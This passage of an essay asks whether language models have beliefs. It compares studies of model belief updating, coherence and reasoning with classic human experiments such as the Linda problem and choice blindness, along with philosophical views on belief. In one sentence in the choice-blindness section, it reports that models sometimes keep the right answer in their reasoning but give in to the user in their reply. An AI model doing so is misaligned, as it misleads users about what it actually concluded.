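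"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name. Sadhu and colleagues compared turns in which the right answer was yes after supporting facts and no after defeating ones. A model that always said yes, or always repeated its last answer, would have a gap of 1 without treating the two kinds of evidence differently. To tell these habits apart, the researchers would also need turns in which the model had answered no and a new fact made yes correct. A model with either habit would still fail the criterion of responsiveness, because its answers would not depend on the evidence.

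Some models correctly labelled a fact as weakening a conclusion but often did not change their answer to match. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 85.1% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer correctly only 14.9% of the time. This is not always a contradiction if belief comes in degrees, because evidence can lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 and "yes" will still be the better answer. The benchmark's rules do not allow for this, but a model may not have interpreted them that strictly.

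The order of the two questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a fact before asking for the answer, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labeled correctly fell from 97% to 26%. The gap for another Gemma model, which had shown no bias on default problems, rose from about zero to 0.26. A small gap on one version of the test is weak evidence that a model weighs contrary evidence fairly.

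### The size and order of updates

A model may update in the right direction but by too much or too little. One way to judge the size of an update is to compare it with the model's own probabilities for the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for pretrained models of up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then begins to name a favourite author. The researchers divided the probability the model assigned to that remark from an admirer of Jane Austen by the probability it assigned to the same remark from an admirer of Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare should be multiplied by this ratio once it has read the remark.

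The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the updates Bayes' theorem requires and those the model makes, both on a logarithmic scale. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and generally rose with model size. The models' updates went in the right direction 64 to 76% of the time.

A correlation does not measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would score 1. The slopes show that every model moved too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.46. If it gave a remark eight times the probability when the speaker was an admirer of Austen, its odds that the speaker preferred Austen would rise by a factor of about 2.6 on average instead of 8. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this, but suspect the cause is that whole remarks are much less probable than authors' names. The test also treats the probability of text as a degree of belief,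 and because the speaker is imaginary, there is no fact about which author they prefer.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, compared models' updates with the truth instead. They assembled 96,000 biological hypotheses with known answers, such as the claim that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. A model read up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and, after each, gave a new probability that the hypothesis was true. On average, the models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after refuting ones, and hardly changed them after inconclusive ones.

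But their updates were too large. Igoe and colleagues measured how much the log odds of a hypothesis being true actually changed for each unit of change in the model's stated log odds. A well-calibrated model would score 1. Qwen3-30B without reasoning scored 0.13, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher but still below 1. At 0.13, evidence that moves the model from 50% to 91% should on average have moved it only to about 57%.

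The two studies do not contradict each other. If a model's probabilities for the evidence exaggerate how informative that evidence is, the model can update less than those probabilities require and still update more than the evidence warrants. The studies also used different models and tasks, so they do not show that language models in general update too much or too little.

The same evidence should have the same effect in any order. Igoe and colleagues found that early results tended to influence models more than later ones. In a version of Qwen3 that they trained to classify hypotheses, this primacy bias was about 1 deciban, enough to turn a 50% forecast into 56%. They also compared the joint effect of a supporting and a refuting result with the sum of their separate effects. For the original Qwen3 without reasoning, the two differed by 7.5 decibans, enough to turn 50% into 85%. The effects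 need to add up exactly only if the results are independent, but it is hard to justify a difference this large by overlap between two experiments.

Igoe and colleagues reduced these errors by training Qwen3 with rewards based on the Brier score of its forecasts. The version that answered without reasoning reached 0.89 on the measure of update size. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts overall but scored only 0.41 on that measure, so accurate final forecasts are not enough to show that a model updated by the right amount on each piece of evidence.

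### What reasoning changes

Reasoning made the most difference on the coin tosses and the default problems, where rules have exceptions. Qwen3-32B's gap on default problems fell from 0.67 to 0.01 when it reasoned first. In default conversations where the right answer changed, it kept its initial answer 48% of the time without reasoning and 3% of the time with it. Both tasks have a definite procedure (keeping a count for the coins, working out which rules still apply for the default problems), and reasoning lets the model write down the intermediate results.

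Reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. GPT-5-mini also reasons, but it had a gap of 0.67 on default problems. It labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts correctly but changed its answer after only 20.3% of them. In the biology study, reasoning reduced primacy bias by about 0.5 decibans both before and after training, but after training, the version without reasoning made slightly better forecasts than the version with reasoning.

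Reasoning can itself entrench a belief on open questions, since He and colleagues found their positive scores in models that were thinking step by step. DeepSeek R1 was significantly less entrenched than the other models in their main comparison, and it was the only one that developers had trained specifically to reason. One model is not enough to establish whether the training was responsible.

Debate, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides, gave mixed results. None of the scores for forecasts was significant, but the scores for scientific papers were often higher than with ordinary reasoning. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a regression across all subjects that debate reduces entrenchment. One turn of debate may also contain more argument than one step of ordinary reasoning, which makes the per-step scores hard to compare.

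The improvement on coins also raises the question of where the belief is. If a model weighs the tosses correctly only after it has written "48 heads in 64 tosses", it is reading the evidence from its own text. People who do sums on paper also rely on what they wrote, and they still believe the total. But someone who had to recount the tosses before every forecast would have a less settled belief than someone who remembered the count.

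### Whether Bayesian updating asks too much

Exact Bayesian updating is a demanding standard because it assumes that a believer starts with a probability for every relevant claim and immediately sees everything that follows from the evidence. No person meets it, and people sometimes keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Igoe and colleagues treat a scientific belief as a single probability so that they can measure it, but acknowledge that belief in the ordinary sense involves more than that. It can also be sensible to depart from Bayesian updating, as Chen and colleagues found when rules of thumb made up for a model's faulty assumptions.

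Velleman's account of belief requires much less, only that truth-tracking mechanisms influence a belief without fully determining it. A model that usually updates in the right direction but only half as far as it should would meet that requirement, as would one that gives early results slightly too much influence. It is harder to excuse GPT-5.1 for keeping its answer after 96.5% of defeating facts, or a weight that changes when someone replaces a list of tosses with its totals. A believer who understood the evidence should avoid both failures, since neither depends on fine calculation.

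In another respect, the Bayesian standard is too weak, because a system can behave like an ideal Bayesian without having the beliefs that would explain the behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets four requirements of increasing difficulty. The model must act as an ideal Bayesian would, represent the right beliefs, use them when choosing, and turn them into a choice in the right way.

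They compared versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend one of three flights to a user over five rounds, learning the user's preferences from each choice. Earlier researchers had trained one version on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong, and another on the flights the user actually chose. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. Neither became significantly less accurate when the evidence came in a different order. Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the first.

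Changing those beliefs in the Bayesian-trained version affected its recommendations, though no single layer or position in the text accounted for the effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that this version chose about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other version's beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use. Giving it beliefs from the Bayesian-trained version improved its choices, but it still chose less well than that version, so part of its shortfall came from how it acted on its beliefs.

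## Human reasoners judged by the same standards

Nobody updates exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, and since the 1960s psychologists have documented much more obvious failures. People judge a detailed description more probable than one part of it alone, and some will argue for the opposite of a moral opinion they wrote down minutes earlier. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people have no beliefs. If language models fail the same tests, anyone who denies that models have beliefs needs another reason to treat the two cases differently.

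### Linda the bank teller

The best-known test of coherence in people uses the conjunction rule, by which the probability that two claims are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most students chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the problem in several ways to help people notice the rule.

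| Version of the problem | Who answered | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

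Physicians made the same mistake despite knowing the subject. Across five medical problems, an average of 91% of them did so, for example by ranking shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis. They had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptom, since 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a question about this rejected that reading.

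Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people who violate the conjunction rule in the Linda problem are sensibly answering a different question. An experimenter who describes Linda at length presumably wants listeners to use the description, but the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. Listeners may therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". When 18 students in Munich explained the word to an imaginary participant with limited German, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Other students first rated how typical a bank teller Linda was, which gave the description a use. Violations of the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. When the researchers asked 20 students how many of 200 women fitted each description, none violated the rule.

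The ambiguity of "probable" seems to explain some of the mistakes but not all. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version without the word, using a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, yet 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, dispute a related proposal that the word "and" causes the mistakes.

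Asking for numbers of people does not always remove the conjunction effect either. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated an experiment that Kahneman and Hertwig had designed together to settle their disagreement. Each of the 1,032 participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. It was 19.6 when the wording was "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread as adding two groups together. But the effect did not appear for James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family. Participants gave an average of 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

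Each person in that study saw only one description of Linda, so no individual contradicted themselves. Filbry and colleagues' models broke the rules of probability far less often when they answered related questions in one conversation than in separate ones. Tversky and Kahneman likewise expected people to do better when they saw the statements about Linda together, but people did about as badly as when they saw them separately. This does not show that the models are more coherent than people, because Tversky and Kahneman wrote the Linda problem to mislead, and the models' questions were not misleading.

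People who break the rule often accept it afterwards. Most of the students did not defend their answers, and one explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Most of a group of 24 physicians seemed surprised and dismayed at their mistakes. But when other students read the correct argument beside one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing.

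### One disease described in two ways

A coherent view should also stay the same when a question is reworded. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 152 students read about a disease that would probably kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which describes the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other description. The Many Labs project repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants in 2014 and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

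This framing effect is stronger evidence about preferences than about beliefs. A student can believe under either description that 200 people will live and 400 will die, and still find certain deaths harder to accept than a certain rescue.

Another problem in the paper tests integration, which here means combining two things people already know. 150 students looked at two choices before making either. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better in either case, but only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the combined amounts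 and chances, all of them chose the better pair.

### Opinions that change between interviews

Researchers usually test the stability of people's beliefs on their political opinions. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides between interviews, although public opinion as a whole hardly moved. Answers two years apart typically agreed no better than answers four years apart, although they should have agreed better if people had been gradually changing their minds.

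Converse explained this by supposing that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest had none and answered at random. Someone guessing between two sides gives the same answer twice half the time. So if 30% of people change sides, another 30% were presumably guessing but repeated their answer, which leaves 40% with a fixed opinion.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blame the survey questions instead. A person with a settled view may misread a question or find that neither answer quite fits, and averaging many questions on one subject removes much of this noise. Suppose that answers to any single question have a correlation of *r* between interviews, and that all the questions measure the same view with independent errors. The average of *k* questions then has a correlation of

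*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.4, averaging ten questions raises the correlation to 0.87.

The averages could be stable even if many of the separate opinions are not. A voter may have a lasting preference for smaller government and no view on a particular housing policy. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found that people held stable views mainly when they knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their own party. On many policy issues, only about 20 to 40% of people held stable views. Smolin and Wilder also infer a model's belief from many answers, but they avoid this difficulty because all the answers concern the same event.

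### Defending an answer one did not give

Some opinions seem to reverse within minutes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled away a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once.

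Weak opinions only partly explain the missed reversals. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more reversals than others did. Hall and colleagues find it hard to accept that an attitude is not real if its holder will defend the opposite moments later, because this would suggest that half the Swedish population has no articulated view on the country's most prominent moral debates.

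Participants may have treated the sheet as evidence of what they thought. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), a similar study of political opinions, people corrected 12% of the altered answers when the researchers used a magic trick on paper, and 41% in a second experiment with a less mysterious procedure. One suggested explanation is that paper surveys don't normally change by themselves, so people conclude that the answers must be theirs. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but if this explanation is right, the participants were responding sensibly to misleading evidence, as a model does when it believes a false report from a search tool.

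Others may notice the change and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs, then showed them the wrong photograph in 8 of 30 trials and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants could identify about five in six of the swaps they had not objected to, and they rarely identified a swap where there had been none. Their pupils had also widened when they saw the swapped photographs they did not object to. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choices they had not made.

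This could mean that some of the people in the park were also going along with the experimenter. Language models sometimes behave similarly, keeping the right answer in their written reasoning but giving in to the user in their reply. The photograph experiment is only indirect evidence about moral opinions, though, and eight swaps are more likely to arouse suspicion than two. In a second experiment with faces, participants identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, so some swaps probably go unnoticed.

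### Corrections that people remember but do not use

In 1994, Johnson and Seifert tested whether people who accept a correction also give up the conclusions they had based on the mistake, a question that involves both responsiveness and integration. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet near the start of the fire contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. People who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the messages also pointed to another cause, such as arson. A 2020 meta-analysis of 32 such studies by Walter and Tukachinsky found that, on average, a small part of the misinformation's influence survives correction.

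Beliefs about oneself can also outlast the evidence for them. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The researchers then explained that they had decided the scores in advance. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores rated theirs. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler replicated this in 2007, but the effect disappeared when they also told participants that the test was bogus. Someone who learns only that their score was false may still trust the reasons they came up with for doing well. The students' continued belief in the original study may therefore have been partly a reasonable response to an incomplete correction.

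These results resemble Sadhu and colleagues' finding that a model could correctly label a fact as weakening its conclusion and then repeat the conclusion. In both cases, recognising a correction is easier than working out everything it changes.

### How much rationality belief requires

Donald Davidson held that a creature with mostly incoherent attitudes would have no beliefs. His principle of charity, which Herrmann and Levinstein use to support their accuracy standard, also requires an interpreter to find a good deal of coherence, because a belief gets its content partly from its connections with other beliefs. If someone says that there is a cloud overhead but denies that clouds are in the sky, that anyone can see them, or that they have anything to do with rain, an interpreter would have little reason to think that this person's belief is about clouds.

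Davidson held that having beliefs requires coherence, but not perfect coherence, so the experiments on people do not refute his view. The students who misjudged Linda had many ordinary, consistent beliefs about bank tellers and feminists, and nobody could describe their mistake if they lacked those beliefs. To explain how someone can be irrational and still have beliefs, Davidson suggested that a mind may have partly separate divisions, each largely coherent.

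In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak requires a believer to make some, but not all, of the inferences that are plainly appropriate, and to remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. He points out that no physical creature could keep all its beliefs consistent. A truth table for *n* independent claims has 2ⁿ lines, so a table for 138 claims has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than 20 billion years to finish.

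People meet this condition despite all the failures above. The strongest language models seem to meet it too, since a single estimate predicts most of their decisions about an uncertain event. But the condition is weak enough that a simple risk calculator would also meet it. Minimal rationality can help show that a system is not disqualified from having beliefs, but other evidence is needed to show that it has them.

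### Beliefs in fragments

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis gave an example of his own inconsistent beliefs. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the angle between the street and the railroad was at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, so the third was false.

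In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis did not believe everything. He did not even believe the three claims taken together. He explained this by saying that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment included the direction of the street, another the direction of the railroad, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Once Lewis put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

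Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can even be an advantage. A creature that automatically believes much of what it perceives will pick up some false beliefs. If all its beliefs formed a single system, one error could affect everything it did, whereas a fragmented mind can limit the error's effects to situations in which the fragment containing it is active.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a fragmented mind by specifying which information is available for which purpose. Many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", but immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. The information is available to them for checking the word but not for finding it. The reversal curse in language models is similar, since a model may be able to state a fact in one direction but not the other.

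Fragmentation could also describe Slocum and colleagues' model that used an inverse-cube law of gravity in calculations but rejected the law when asked to criticise it. The model might believe the law for one purpose and disbelieve it for another. But this explanation could excuse any inconsistency, because even a system that answered at random could have a separate fragment for every question. Lewis's fragments explain more, because each would have guided many decisions about getting around Princeton, and they merged once Lewis considered them together. Researchers could look for the same features in a model by checking whether each supposed fragment predicts answers to new questions, and whether the conflict disappears when a single task requires both fragments.

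### Grammar and delusions

Stephen Stich's "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978) uses integration to distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information, such as stored rules of grammar that speakers follow but cannot state. Suppose a linguist's brain stores such a rule, and the linguist also believes that if this rule exists, a famous theory is wrong. The linguist will not conclude that the theory is wrong, because the stored rule cannot serve as a premise. If the linguist believed that the rule existed, they would easily draw that conclusion. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because they can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones.

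By this standard, if a claim about oven temperature implanted in a model changes the maintenance budget it proposes for a bakery, that is better evidence of belief than a successful truth probe. But Stich's distinction must be a matter of degree, because the students who chose the worse pair of gambles also failed to combine two things they knew.

Delusions are a harder case, because people sincerely assert them but often do not integrate them with anything else. A person with Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced their spouse, yet not look for the real one. Gregory Currie has proposed that people with delusions mistake something they imagine for a belief. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), argues that delusions are beliefs. Ordinary superstitions and prejudices also conflict with people's other beliefs, survive contrary evidence and influence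 action unevenly. If these failures ruled out belief, they would rule out many ordinary beliefs too.

Bortolotti's argument is convincing against the view that belief requires full integration. It leaves open whether some delusions are too isolated to be usefully called beliefs. Schwitzgebel's "in-between believing" may describe those cases better.

### People and models on the same tasks

Defenders of belief in language models can use an argument of the same form as Bortolotti's. Smolin and Wilder note that people show all the contradictions that critics hold against models. People turn vague beliefs into exact numbers and actions imperfectly, and the result depends on how the question is asked. Researchers have given people and models the same problems to find out how similar their failures are.

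Binz and Schulz (2023) found in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* that GPT-3 made the usual human mistake on the Linda problem, judging it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is weak evidence that the model reasoned as people do, because its training text probably contained discussions of the problem. Small changes to such problems could also make GPT-3 give badly wrong answers.

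*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on problems in which logic could conflict with common knowledge. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with what they already believed. Information that should have been irrelevant therefore affected their reasoning, though it is often useful outside a logic test.

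Probability estimates offer a more exact comparison. Costello and Watts (2014) proposed that people estimate probabilities by counting remembered cases, and miscount each case with a small probability *d*. If the true proportion is *p*, the average estimate is

(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *d*(1 − 2*p*).

Suppose *d* is 0.1, and that the probability of rain with wind is 0.2 and of rain without wind 0.3. The average estimates will be 0.26 and 0.34, which add up to 0.60, more than the average estimate for rain, which will be the correct 0.50. For some other rules, the errors cancel out. For example, the estimates for "rain" and "wind" should add up to the same total as those for "rain and wind" and "rain or wind". People's average estimates broadly follow this pattern, failing some rules and satisfying others.

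Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' estimates depart from the rules of probability in systematic ways similar to people's. This weakens the case for inferring incoherent beliefs from incoherent answers, because a noisy method of estimation can produce incoherent answers from coherent information. The finding is less useful as evidence that models have beliefs, because they may only be imitating human mistakes.

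Other mistakes look less human. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models tasks from the psychology of reasoning. The models' wrong answers often differed from typical human ones, and a model could answer the same problem differently on different runs. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and Smolin and Wilder found much smaller framing effects in the most capable models they tested.

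### What human failures can excuse

According to the parity argument, people have beliefs even though they fail these tests, so failing them cannot by itself show that a model has no beliefs. The argument works against anyone who treats perfect coherence, stability, integration or responsiveness as necessary for belief. But it only answers an objection and gives no evidence that models have beliefs, since a random number generator would fail the tests too.

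Whether people fail less often than language models depends on the test. Most people fail the Linda problem even when they see both statements together, but almost anyone who secretly chose an animal in Twenty Questions would still have it in mind five questions later. People's advantage in Twenty Questions may reflect memory more than belief, so a fair comparison would have to give people and models the same information and the same chance to make notes.

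The critic could also say that people fail in different ways from models. People's mistakes often have a recognisable cause, such as Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and people can learn from them. Lewis permanently corrected his mental map of Princeton, whereas a model that accepts a correction in one conversation usually starts the next without it. This difference seems important, but it doesn't show that the model had no belief during the first conversation, because a person with severe amnesia also loses corrections and still has beliefs.

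The best reply is that we have independent reasons to attribute beliefs to humans. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people explained and predicted one another's behaviour by their beliefs and desires long before anyone could look inside a brain. People also share an evolutionary and cultural history, which gives each of us reason to interpret others as being like ourselves. Language models do not share that history, and we have no comparably long record of explaining their behaviour this way.

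An observer can reasonably draw different conclusions when a person and a model fail the same test, without using a double standard, if the observer was more confident beforehand that the person has beliefs. Suppose a system without beliefs is four times as likely to fail the test as a system with them. If the observer starts out 99.9% sure that the person has beliefs, a failure lowers this only to 99.6%. If the observer starts out 50% sure that the model has beliefs, the same failure lowers this to 20%.

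The human experiments also help show how much a failure should count. About 85% of people fail the plain Linda problem. If that rate holds for believers in general, a model's failure lowers the probability that it has beliefs only from 50% to 46%, even if every system without beliefs fails too. But none of 86 people failed the test that Tversky and Kahneman gave after adding up the gambles. If a model understood the numbers and still chose the worse pair, that would be a much better reason to doubt that it has beliefs. Both conclusions assume that human failure rates are a fair guide to how other believers would perform, which is uncertain for a system with such a different memory and history.

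If predictions like those of Smolin and Wilder also succeed for agents working on long tasks, the claim that models have beliefs will begin to have the kind of independent support that the same claim about humans had before brain scans. Imitation of human text would explain some of that success, so the most useful predictions would concern situations people have rarely written about.
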